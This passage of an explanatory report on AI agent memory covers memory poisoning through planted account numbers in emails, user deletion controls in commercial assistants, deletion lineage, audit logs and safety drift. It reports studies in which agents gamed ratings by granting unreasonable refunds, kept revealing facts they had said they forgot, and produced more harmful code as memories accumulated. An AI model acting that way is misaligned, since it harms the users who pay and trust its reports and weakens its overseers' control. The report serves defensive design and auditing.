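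Motwani did not measure how many harmless memories this removed. The labels covered everything the agent wrote in a session after reading an outside document, so the removal would also have deleted a genuine billing contact noted in the same session as a planted account number. According to Motwani, *MemSecBench* identifies this kind of loss as the main obstacle to repair.

A designer can reduce the damage by recording the exact document behind each claim. The software can also set doubtful entries aside instead of deleting them, so the user can restore the genuine ones. Values the user approved should keep a link to their original document, because an approval may have been the mistake that let the attack succeed. These measures can't recover money the agent has already sent.

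### Do people read confirmation prompts?

All of these designs eventually depend on somebody noticing that an account number is wrong. Motwani varied how often the simulated user approved a planted value when asked. With Llama, attacks succeeded 5% of the time when the user approved one in ten of these requests, and 15% when the user approved half. The rules blocked planted instructions and contradictions, so in effect the user could only be asked about the ten planted items that filled a gap. Even a user who approved everything would probably have let through only about a third of the attacks.

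For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, the rate stayed at zero however careless the user was, because these models never proposed an untrusted value for a real action. An enforced gate catches untrusted values that the model misses, while a cautious model keeps bad prompts from reaching a tired user, so the two protect against different failures.

Neither Motwani nor *PerMIT* tested their prompts on people. Motwani cites field studies of browser security warnings, in which the share of people who clicked through varied widely and could be high. He also cites an argument by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi that repeated approval requests from agents wear down the scrutiny those requests rely on. Someone facing their fortieth prompt of the week may not compare two account numbers digit by digit.

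A second model can check the prompts instead. In *PerMIT*'s tests, no attacks succeeded when a model acted as the gate. But at most 10% succeeded even with a gate that approved everything, so the checking model accounts for only part of that result. Across the four main agent models, the checkers also rejected between 8% and 32% of harmless requests. Like any other screen, a model that judges a value from its wording and context has difficulty detecting a plausible false account number.

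Users can also share the work of approving entries. *PerMIT* lets an entry skip the gate once enough other users have approved it, and in a simulation with 120 users this cut each person's approvals by 38%. This suits common knowledge, such as how to reset a particular router. It can't help with a fact that only one user could check, and it is less safe when reviewers all make the same mistake.

The most reliable way to reduce prompts is to check the memory against another source. When Kwon gave the access agent a correct staff directory to compare with its memory, the agent made no wrong decisions and stopped referring requests to people. Checking a supplier's account against the company's register would settle most invoices without a prompt. A new supplier or a change of bank would still need one, and a person should be paying attention in those cases.

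The prompt should make the old and new account numbers easy to compare. It could show them side by side, state that the new one came from an email, and ask the user to call the supplier on a number already on file. If the user rejects the new number, the software should set it aside permanently. Otherwise the attacker gets another chance with every invoice, and a user who rejects nine prompts out of ten would have a 41% chance of approving the false account at least once in five months.

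## Letting users see, correct and delete what is stored

An operator can clean up after an attack, but often only the user knows that an ordinary memory is wrong or unwelcome. The user may have outgrown an allergy, left a job, or noticed a stored statement that was never true. Assistants offer several controls for such memories, but some of these controls don't delete anything.

### Five acts with similar names

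Controls that sound alike can do five different things to a stored fact.

- Hiding takes an item off the screen. Archiving a chat in ChatGPT does this, but it doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.
- Stopping mentions changes only the agent's replies, as ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" does.
- Pausing stops the agent from using its memory for a while but keeps the contents.
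- Deleting the note removes the entry that the software wrote about the user.
- Deleting the source removes the chat, file or email that the entry came from.

Pausing memory has different effects in Claude and ChatGPT. Suppose someone switches memory off for a month while going through a divorce. If they paused Claude's memory, Anthropic says the chats from that month won't be added to it later. If they turned off ChatGPT's memory and later turn it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in the history, including any about the divorce.

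### One allergy in ChatGPT

A user might tell ChatGPT about a peanut allergy, upload the test results, and connect a Gmail account that contains the clinic's letter. As of October 2026, the allergy could then be in the chat, a saved memory, the memory summary, the uploaded file and the inbox. The table shows what OpenAI says each control does.

| Control | What it does | What survives |
|---|---|---|
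| Archive the chat | Hides the chat | Everything |
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the allergy | Everything |
| Turn Memory off | Stops ordinary personalisation from memory | The chat, which can supply new memories later |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chat and the saved memory |
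| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the remembered information shown in the summary | The chat |
| Delete the saved memory | Deletes that entry | The chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Delete the chat | Removes it from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | The saved memory, and the test results if ChatGPT saved them separately |
| Delete the file | Deletes the saved copy of the test results | The chat about them |
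| Disconnect Gmail | Ends ChatGPT's access to the letter | The letter, and any chat that already used it |

No single control removes every record of the allergy. A user who wants them all gone should probably delete the sources first, because a chat left in the history could supply the same fact again. They can then delete the saved memory and check the summary.

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat beyond the 30-day limit if security or the law requires it, or if it has already removed the details linking the chat to the account. Turning memory off doesn't affect a separate safety feature, which may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

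OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that can leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't list individually. So a user who finds no mention of peanuts there can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of the allergy. The survey *Always-On Agents* credits ChatGPT with many user controls but finds OpenAI's public account weaker on where derived memories come from and how deletion affects them.

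The summary is best kept short, since few people would read a list of two thousand items. But a search box below it could cover everything the model might receive. Searching for "peanut" would then show any matching chats, notes, files and emails together, each with its own delete button.

### Claude's two designs

Claude's memory has had two designs, which handle a deleted chat in opposite ways. Anthropic has moved most users to the newer design, while some Enterprise accounts still have the older one.

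| | Older daily summary | Newer separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude keeps | One summary of chats outside projects | Individual topics |
| When it updates | Every 24 hours, or at once if the user asks for a change | During the chat |
| How a user removes one fact | By editing the summary or asking Claude to | By editing or deleting the topic, or asking Claude to |
| What happens after the user deletes a chat | Material from that chat leaves the summary within 24 hours | Topics based on that chat stay until the user deletes them |

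The daily summary suits people who want to remove information by deleting conversations. Someone who regrets a chat about their marriage can delete it, and what Claude learned from it is deleted too. However, the summary can be a day out of date, and it combines separate facts in one text. If a user edits out a fact but keeps the chat it came from, the software also has to keep a record of the edit, or the next summary could restore the fact.

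Memory stored as separate topics is easier to inspect and correct. If a deadline moves, the next conversation can use the new date, and a correction to one topic applies to every later conversation. But a user who deletes the chat about their marriage may leave behind a topic they didn't know Claude had saved. The same thing happens when a chat expires under a company's retention policy, so saved topics can outlast the records that would show whether they are accurate.

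A designer could combine the advantages of both by storing a link from each topic to the chats it came from. When a user deletes a chat, the software could list the linked topics and offer to delete them too. Offering a choice is better than deleting them automatically, because someone who deletes an old chat about restaurants may still want the agent to remember the allergy they mentioned in it.

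### Gemini's memory summary

Google introduced a similar page for Gemini in autumn 2026. It gathers what Gemini has stored from chats and connected apps, including health details and where the user lives. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found the page more reliable than asking Gemini what it remembers, because Gemini's answers don't always include everything.

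The page has no delete button for individual memories, so users either edit the text or type an instruction. After Ellis typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats", Gemini could no longer give the number of cats she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats.

A note that a user "removed information about cats" is harmless, but a note that a user "removed information about counselling" would reveal most of what the user wanted to hide. The software may still need a record of the deletion so that it doesn't save the same fact again from an old email. It should keep that record where the model can't read it.

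Editing the summary doesn't remove the sources either. To stop Gemini from using a past chat for personalisation, the user has to delete that chat, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Deleting an email in Gmail may take days to affect Gemini, and disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete what Gemini's activity log already contains. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original.

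### Temporary chats

All three companies also offer chats that stay out of memory from the start. Anthropic calls its version incognito chats. The table draws on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and Google's notice.

| | Does it read memory? | Does it write memory? | How long does the company keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before starting | No, unless the user saves the chat | Up to 30 days |
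| Claude | No, but it can see the user's stated preferences and styles | No | 30 days, or longer under some organisations' policies |
| Gemini | It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context | No | 72 hours |

A temporary chat that reads memory may not give users a fresh opinion. For example, if a ChatGPT user asks for a second opinion on a career decision in a personalised temporary chat, stored memories of their ambitions may shape the answer.

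A temporary chat can disappear from the user's view while the company still has a copy. On Claude's business plans, account owners can export employees' incognito chats. If a temporary ChatGPT chat sends data to an outside service through a custom assistant, that service may keep the data for longer than 30 days.

Users also have to choose a temporary chat before typing anything sensitive. ChatGPT lets them save a temporary chat afterwards, and it can then feed memory like any other chat. Claude doesn't allow this. It does let users turn memory off for a single ordinary chat, but that chat stays in the history, where Claude can find it in later searches.

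### Asking the agent to forget

Many people would tell the agent to forget something, but this can fail. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it repeated the fact in the next exchange. With Microsoft's Copilot, the user deleted a fact from the saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot agreed but later mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history. These single examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

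*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on a larger scale with six memory systems used by developers. Its 50 long, invented dialogues contained 135 requests to forget something. Some requests covered a single fact, and others covered a whole category, a period of time, or a conclusion that the user had never stated. Each dialogue had a second version with small talk in place of the requests, so a system got no credit for "forgetting" something it had never stored.

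To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even when questioned with tricks such as role play, and keep unrelated memories intact. It also had to be able to learn similar facts afterwards. The best result was 2 passes out of 135, and most systems passed none.

In most systems, a user's request to forget something never led to a deletion. The simplest system stored "please forget my address" as another memory. LangMem did delete facts, but with one of the models it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to forget. Replacing a fact appeared to work much better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value was often still in storage, and the systems revealed it when asked trick questions.

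The pass mark is very strict, and a consumer product with a delete button could do better. The results still suggest that a designer shouldn't leave deletion to the model's judgement. When a user says "forget my allergy", the model can search for matching items, but the software should then list them, ask the user to confirm, and delete them.

### How deletion reaches derived items

Deleting a note or a chat does not delete what the agent derived from it. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who tells her agent her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice deletes her message, the code can still be in the summary, the fact and the profile entry.

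*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reveal a secret after the message containing it has been deleted. It compared pairs of agents. One agent in each pair received an invented secret and wrote a summary containing it before the original message was deleted. The other never received the secret. When asked a single direct question, the first agent revealed the secret in 68% of cases in one set of tests and 64% in another, while the second agent never did.

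The summaries in that test copied their sources word for word, but models can also recover information without an exact copy. In another test, the researchers stored the three parts of a secret code separately, along with a rule for combining them. Three models then reconstructed the full code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though a search for the complete code would have found nothing to delete.

To delete a message thoroughly, the software follows the lineage links from it to everything derived from it, and deletes those items too. It then rebuilds any summary that also drew on other sources, using only the sources that remain. When Saleh and colleagues did this, recovery of the secrets fell to zero in every setting they tried. This is a best-case result, because their software had a complete record of which summary came from which message.

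The software also has to clear search indexes and caches. Ameur and colleagues tested mem0, a memory system for developers, with six user messages containing three secrets. They searched for the topics to forget and deleted every match. No live memory then mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files. Its history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design, and its search database still contained them too. Deleting the embeddings also matters, because an attacker can often recover much of the original text from them.

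Deleted data can also remain in backups. Operators usually can't remove a single user's entry from a backup, so they let old backups expire on a fixed schedule. Until then, they need to keep a list of recent deletions and reapply them if they restore a backup. Otherwise, recovering from a server failure could bring back deleted data, such as Alice's door code.

Ameur and colleagues avoid the wait with Linera, a system that encrypts each memory with a key calculated partly from the keys of the items the memory came from. When Alice deletes her message, Linera makes that message's key impossible to calculate. The summary, the fact and the profile entry then become unreadable everywhere, including in backups, without the software having to find the copies.

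The researchers planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a language model write memories from those conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched the files as an attacker who also held the current keys would.

| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate encryption key for each item | 67 |
| Linera, with the likeliest sources recorded | 13 |
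| Linera, with every possible source recorded | 0 |

Separate keys protected the deleted messages but not the model's own notes about them, where nearly all the secrets survived. Any other message in which Alice mentioned the code also stays readable, and encryption can't remove a copy that someone took before she deleted the original.

### When one summary has many sources

The difference between 13 and 0 comes from how the software decides what a memory was derived from. If it records only the three likeliest sources, judged by how close they are in meaning to the new memory, it sometimes misses the one that mattered. To be sure of catching every source, it has to record everything the model could see when it wrote the memory. A model writing a summary often sees a whole conversation plus earlier summaries, so each memory ends up with many recorded sources, and deleting any one of them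 deletes the memory.

If users delete a random fraction p of their messages, a memory with f sources survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If users delete 1% of their messages, a memory with 4 source messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one with 180 has a 16% chance. In the experiment, memories written from whole sessions had about 180 sources on average, though the number varied a lot. Deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of these memories. When the model wrote notes from only four messages at a time and saw no earlier summaries, the same deletions erased 3.8% of the notes.

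Rebuilding can restore most of what is lost. With whole-session summaries, a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the 1% deletion, then returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the affected summaries. The score measures word overlap with the correct answers, on questions that the remaining messages could still answer. With four-message notes, it was 31.8 before the deletion and barely fell, so these notes were both more useful and easier to delete from. However, they copied secrets word for word more often, so lineage links matter even more for them.

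These tests used fairly small models, but the arithmetic applies to any model that reads many sources at once. A profile that ChatGPT or Gemini builds from years of chats might have thousands of sources. If the user deletes one of them, the company can rebuild the whole profile, ask a model to edit out the relevant fact, or leave the profile alone. Rebuilding is the most reliable option but needs the most computing. Editing needs less, but the model may miss a paraphrase, as the guesses about likely sources did.

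Rebuilding a summary also requires its other sources to still exist. If the operator has deleted old transcripts to save space or protect privacy, it has nothing to rebuild a year-old summary from, and the user could lose the whole summary after one deletion request. Keeping short, dated entries as the lasting record avoids this.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, shows the model only the past messages most relevant to each new question and records which ones it used. Fewer replies then depend on any one message, so deleting that message removes less of the history. Limiting the model to the most recent messages doesn't achieve this, because each reply can carry information forward. In one of her examples, an assistant that saw only the last five messages still revealed the user's city in an answer, long after the message naming it had dropped out of view.

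### What users know and want

A delete button helps only users who know that something has been stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved on 80 users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users had requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated it for research.

ChatGPT had created 96% of these entries without an explicit request. Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of entries, and special-category data such as health information in 7%. Psychological information appeared in 52%, most often a wish or a goal but sometimes loneliness or a fear of failure. More than a third of the users had health information in memory, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save it unless the user asked.

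Some of these figures are approximate. The researchers counted an entry as requested only if the user's message contained a word such as "remember" or "store", so they may have missed requests that were phrased differently. A language model did much of the labelling, and on personal data it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The entries also come from ChatGPT's older list of saved memories, which predates the background rewriting that now produces its summary.

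Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure measures how many of a memory's words appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap was 47% when they compared each memory with only the message that triggered it. A language model that judged meaning instead rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from the user's words, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Most entries were fair, but a user with a hundred entries might have about nine worth correcting.

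Users often misunderstand how memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, most of them students or graduates in their twenties. Some believed that memory ended when they closed the chat window. Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's training, or imagined the model choosing what to note down. Several, including an AI researcher, said they didn't know. Users who think memory ends with the chat have no reason to look for a memory page.

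The interviewees wanted to review, edit, delete and categorise their memories, and to control what the system inferred about them. Perhaps few people use the controls that already exist. In a small study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three participants said before the study that they used temporary chats, and two said they deleted their chat history.

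Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people in the United States about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents in *What should AI forget?*. They sorted the information into 15 categories, which included health, money and religion, but also a low opinion of oneself, quarrels with colleagues or friends, and moments of shame or loneliness. A legal list of sensitive data would miss much of this. The study recruited people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so it doesn't show how common the wish is.

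Many participants didn't know whether a remark had entered memory or just stayed in the chat. They found it tedious to hunt through long lists, and some kept deleting the same thing because they weren't sure the deletion had worked. They often needed to share details about an illness or a relationship to get useful help, but wanted to do so without creating a permanent record.

A deletion receipt would address some of these complaints. It could list what the software had removed, which summaries it was rebuilding, and the date by which the last backup would expire. It should also list anything the software hadn't removed, such as an email that still contains the fact.

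### Defaults

When the agent adds nearly all entries without being asked, the default settings determine most of what it stores. Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts but off for Team and Enterprise accounts until an owner turns it on. Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months by default, but users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

Xu and colleagues tested a more protective default with a prototype called FENCE. It protects all 15 categories at first, and users switch off the ones they don't need. If a conversation touches on a protected category, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours, unless the user decides otherwise. The agent can still use the information during the conversation.

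Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page in the same hour-long session. They found FENCE easier to use and understand, and trusted it more. The session used a made-up account and invented situations, so it couldn't show whether people would later miss what FENCE had kept out.

Users would probably miss some of what FENCE forgets. Health is one of its protected categories, so by default it would forget a peanut allergy. It also forgets whole conversations at a time, so if the user mentioned the allergy while planning a dinner party, the agent would lose the guest list and the date too.

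A sensible default for whether to ask before saving a memory would depend on how much harm an unwanted memory could do and how likely the user is to notice it. The agent could save ordinary preferences automatically and list them in an occasional review. It could ask before saving anything sensitive, anything about another person, or anything it had inferred, and show the exact sentence it proposed to keep. A user who reads "You are allergic to peanuts. Save this?" can agree with one tap, or explain that their daughter has the allergy.

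## Keeping records so that others can check the agent

An investigator usually needs to know what an agent remembered when it acted, but a memory page shows only what it remembers now. If an agent pays an invoice to account 4471 and someone corrects the stored number the next day, the store will contain the right account number but no record of why the money went to the wrong account.

Several parties might investigate that payment. The operator needs the whole chain from the stranger's email to the saved note to the payment so that it can find the fault. An employer needs to know what the agent did in the company's name, but not what an employee told the agent about their divorce. An outside auditor needs records that the operator can't quietly rewrite. A safety team looks for patterns across many users and months, so it needs old copies of the memory to test but usually doesn't need names.

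Anyone checking an agent has to establish what it knew when it acted, who wrote that information, and what has changed since. *Always-On Agents*, a survey that counts 88 works, calls research on this "sparse" and "shallow". It notes that if the software didn't record where memories came from, an auditor can inspect only the memories' current values, and attempts to roll the memory back fail.

### What the record has to contain

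A useful record contains every version of every memory item, a log of each read and write, and the exact memories that were in the context window when the agent took each action.

A log can mention an action but give too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore scores a log both on how many important actions it mentions and on whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that says "payment made" without the account number would do well only on the first score.

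The contents of the context window are often the hardest part to recover. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk before and after each action. OpenClaw records messages, tool calls and their results in transcripts, but doesn't store the full text that the model received. It sometimes keeps a list of the memory files it loaded, but the list may describe only the latest state. An investigator can partly rebuild an old version of a memory file from the agent's recorded edits, but those records don't include changes that the owner made in a text editor. OpenClaw also deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours.

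Software can avoid this problem if it builds the context window from the log. In *L3M* (2026), a single process adds numbered entries to a log that nothing may overwrite, and fixed rules turn the log into the model's input. Anyone with the log can recompute that input, including the places where a summary replaced older messages. *Springdrift* (2026) keeps an agent's settings, memory and logs in git, the version-control system programmers use for code. An auditor can compare the agent's state on any two dates without access to the running system.

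However, an operator can rewrite a git history that it controls, so the auditor should regularly receive a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the latest version. If the operator later alters an old entry, the hashes will no longer match.

In Anthropic's developer tools, each version of an item identifies the human user, service account, API key (a program's login credential) or agent session that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. When an agent writes the item, the record identifies the session but not the person who started it. An investigator therefore also needs the session's record, especially to discover that the agent copied account 4471 from an email.

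Asking the agent to cite its sources doesn't fully solve this. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that such citations may cover only part of the history behind a memory, so a valid memory can look unsupported. Its audit method searches earlier conversations for up to 12 more passages before judging the memory. As with deletion, it is safer to record everything the model could see.

### Text, vectors and weights

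Plain text is the easiest format for people to inspect. OpenClaw's memories are ordinary text files, so an investigator can open one and read "Supplier account: 4471", or compare two versions to see exactly which words changed.

OpenClaw can also build a search index of embeddings from those files. Each embedding is a list of several hundred numbers, so a person can't read a word like "peanuts" in it. Software can show which items were closest to a request, and how close, but only if it has kept the original text and the same embedding model. An auditor should therefore use the index to check how the agent found a memory and read the text to see what the memory said.

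Changes to a model's weights are the hardest to inspect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let two small models train themselves on coding tasks the models had generated, and measured their safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, so there was no single bad lesson to find and remove. Additional safety training afterwards raised one such model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

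Developers can still control weight changes one whole version at a time. Alibaba's *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) keeps the weights fixed while the agent serves users, and its developers test and number each update before release. They can return to an earlier version, but that also removes everything useful the model has learned since.

### Why a readable note does not prove a cause

If account 4471 appears in the context window, the agent could have used it but may not have. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with three memory systems. Their recorder sat between the agent's software and the model, so it captured even memories that the software inserted without saving to its own history. An AI judge then compared each memory with what the agent already knew and what it did next.

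Most of the memories were irrelevant to the task, and the agents left 51–80% of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. Task outcomes also didn't reliably show whether a memory had helped or harmed. Of the runs in which a memory helped, 23.2% still failed, and 5 of the 16 runs in which a memory did harm succeeded. The judge could assess only apparent influence, because an agent's actions may match the advice in a memory for some other reason.

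The agent's own account is incomplete too. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini release only summaries of a model's reasoning. *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for programmers, handles this by labelling its evidence. For each memory in view, it reports whether the agent broke a stored rule, the memory shaped the work, or the memory had no visible effect. It marks findings based on the agent's citations as "self-reported" and those from a separate review of the transcript as "audit-found". In one example, the review finds that an agent entered a charge as 12.5 despite a stored rule. The agent's citations might not have revealed this mistake.

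Replaying the request with and without the memory gives stronger evidence. The same input can produce different results, so an investigator needs many replays. If the agent leaves out the satay in 19 of 20 replays with the peanut note and 4 of 20 without it, the note almost certainly affects the order. But if the context window also contains the note "Avoids peanuts and most Thai food", removing either note alone may change nothing, so the investigator should also try removing both. Replays need the full context window and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

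### Drift without an attacker

An agent can become less safe as its memories accumulate, even if nobody has planted any of them. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through ordinary software tasks for three rounds and save lessons about what worked. They then asked it for harmful code. With the same model weights, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the lessons and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

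They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten questions make a small test, and newer models have replaced those in the study, but readable logs let the researchers find the event that changed the agent's behaviour, which they could not do for the models that retrained themselves.

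A simple chart of mistakes over time can mislead, because the agent's work may change as well as its memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, using emails from the period before its collapse. Violations rose with memory on, but they also rose with memory off, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

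The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and varied only the memory. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions, tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 harmless requests, and prevented it from saving anything during the test. They counted a violation only if the agent's reply was unsafe with memory, its reply to the same request was safe without memory, and the unsafe material could be traced to a memory.

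Researchers tested eight memory designs in a simulated medical practice, a simulated university office and the Enron mailboxes. Violations generally rose as memory grew. In the two simulated offices, designs that searched widely through a long history reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while a design limited to recent conversations mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The trend remained when the order of the interactions was shuffled, so the accumulated content mattered more than its sequence. They had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary office should expect. A random sample of requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

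Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to do worse. In one case, a summary combined two employees' severance payments into "£15K–£25K for European staff", and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. Each original email was accurate, and no attacker was involved.

A second experiment used OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw. Each agent had a saved note describing a routine task in a way that could expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers left that note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless conversations between developers. Exposures became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and agent tested, and no agent pointed out the danger. Someone who reviewed each new conversation separately would have found nothing wrong, so reviewers also have to test the memory as a whole.

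Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent three rounds of related decisions and saving each answer as a memory for the next round, along with simulated feedback that favours unsafe shortcuts. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent might save a convoluted workaround as its standard method and then never look for a better one.

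### Reviewing and rolling back a tier

Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method for measuring drift would also work as a routine check. An operator can run a fixed set of requests against a read-only copy of the memory every week and compare the results with those of the same agent without memory. The set should include requests the agent ought to refuse and requests that need a stored safety fact, such as an allergy.

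When a test fails, versioned memory makes the cause easier to find. If behaviour changed abruptly and stayed changed, the operator can test the middle version, discard the half of the history that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 64 versions, that takes six rounds of tests. In the customer-service simulation, a reviewer would have needed to read only the memories from rounds 50 to 60. Gradual drift has no turning point, so the remedy is more likely to be a narrower search or a shorter history.

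Reviewers need to see deletions as well as additions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a memory system tuned only for task success may gradually discard a note such as "do not execute user-provided code without sandboxing", because most tasks don't need it. Reviewers who see only the current memory would then have no way to tell that the rule had existed.

Software can also check memories just before the model receives them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for retrieved memories that don't match the request, such as a different patient's record. It caught 97% of violations in the medical tests and 98% in the university tests before the agent replied. Its published scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms, so it would be better for the agent to answer without the suspect memory than to interrupt a person each time.

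Telling the model to treat memories as references rather than rules helped less. In the harmful-code test by Shao and colleagues, the instruction raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

If reviewers can't identify the bad item, they can restore an earlier version of the memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write and lets the user ask for an earlier one in ordinary words. Restoring everything at once keeps the memories consistent with each other, but it also removes good memories saved since then. If the user mentioned a peanut allergy on 3 March, restoring the version from 1 March would make the agent forget it.

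Tiers reduce this loss because an operator could restore the agent's self-written lessons to the last version that passed the tests and leave the user's own facts alone. The operator would then have to reapply recent deletions, as with a restored backup, and remove summaries based on the bad lessons. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* notes that a rollback is complete only for the derived items that somebody has discovered.

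### What current products let people check

Anthropic and Google both offer developers version histories for agent memory, described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* and Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*.

| | Anthropic's memory stores | Google's Memory Bank |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves a version | At every change | At every change, unless the developer turns this off |
| How long versions last | 30 days, and longer for the most recent ones | 365 days, unless the developer chooses another period |
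| What happens to them after a deletion | They stay for their usual period | They are available for up to 48 hours |
| Help with tracing | Names the user, program or session that made the change | Keeps what the system extracted before merging it, and lets developers label its source |
| How to roll back | Write the old text back as a new version | Use a rollback command |

Google's shorter retention period after a deletion is better for privacy, but an investigator who starts on the third day is too late. Developers who use Anthropic's stores can export versions to keep them longer.

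Anthropic also lets developers attach a store as read-only, and the file system enforces this. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user. But stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns that this exposes them to memory poisoning. Anthropic's version of "dreaming" writes the consolidated memories to a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so a reviewer can compare the two before the agent uses the new one.

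The Claude app gives employers much less detail. In company accounts, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off but not when a member edits a memory. Owners can see members' memories only in data exports. If an employee corrects a false account number after a payment, a later export would show the corrected memory, and the audit log would not record the edit.

This is defensible for an assistant that also learns about people's private lives, because a log of every edit would show an employer what its staff wanted to remove, but it is a poor choice for an agent that pays invoices. A company could use the developer tools for the payment agent and let users control the personal assistant's memory.

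Owners can also destroy evidence by turning memory off for the organisation, because Anthropic then immediately deletes every member's memories. An owner who suspects memory poisoning might do this as a precaution and erase the planted note along with everything else, so owners should export the data first.

Retention settings may not cover every product either. Owners of Enterprise accounts can set a custom retention period of at least 30 days for chats, but Anthropic says this setting doesn't apply to Managed Agents, the service that uses the memory stores described above.

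ChatGPT offers version history for saved memories on some plans and platforms. OpenAI leaves the list of memory sources out of shared conversation links, so the recipient can't check which memories shaped the replies. The safety feature also keeps working after a user turns memory off. There is a good case for this when someone may be in danger, but it means the user's settings don't show everything that influenced a reply. An auditor would need a separate record of each time the feature was used and why.

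### Keeping a log and a promise to forget

A complete log would copy every memory into a place where the user can't delete it. If Alice deletes her door code, the operator still has it in the log of every context window where it appeared. But if the operator erases those entries, it may be unable to explain why the agent gave the code to a visitor.

Operators can keep less in the log, keep it for less time, or let fewer people open it.

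| Design | What is left after a user deletes an item | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Who changed which item, and when | What the item said |
| Hashes | A way to check whether a known text matches the item | Any text that nobody else has kept |
| Full log for 30 days | Everything until the log expires | The evidence for any incident discovered later |
| Sealed full log | Everything, but only for approved investigations | Quick access and routine searches for patterns |

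Metadata would show that an agent session wrote a note on the day a stranger's email arrived, but not whether the note contained account 4471 or a harmless reminder.

Hashes let an investigator test a specific suspicion. If the company still has the stranger's email, the investigator can hash the suspect text from it and compare the result with the deleted note's hash. The two will match only if the agent copied the text exactly. Hashes can also reveal short secrets. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possibilities, so a computer can hash them all in a moment and find the one that matches. Anthropic's redaction feature avoids this by removing the hash, size and file path along with the text, but it keeps a record of who made the change and when.

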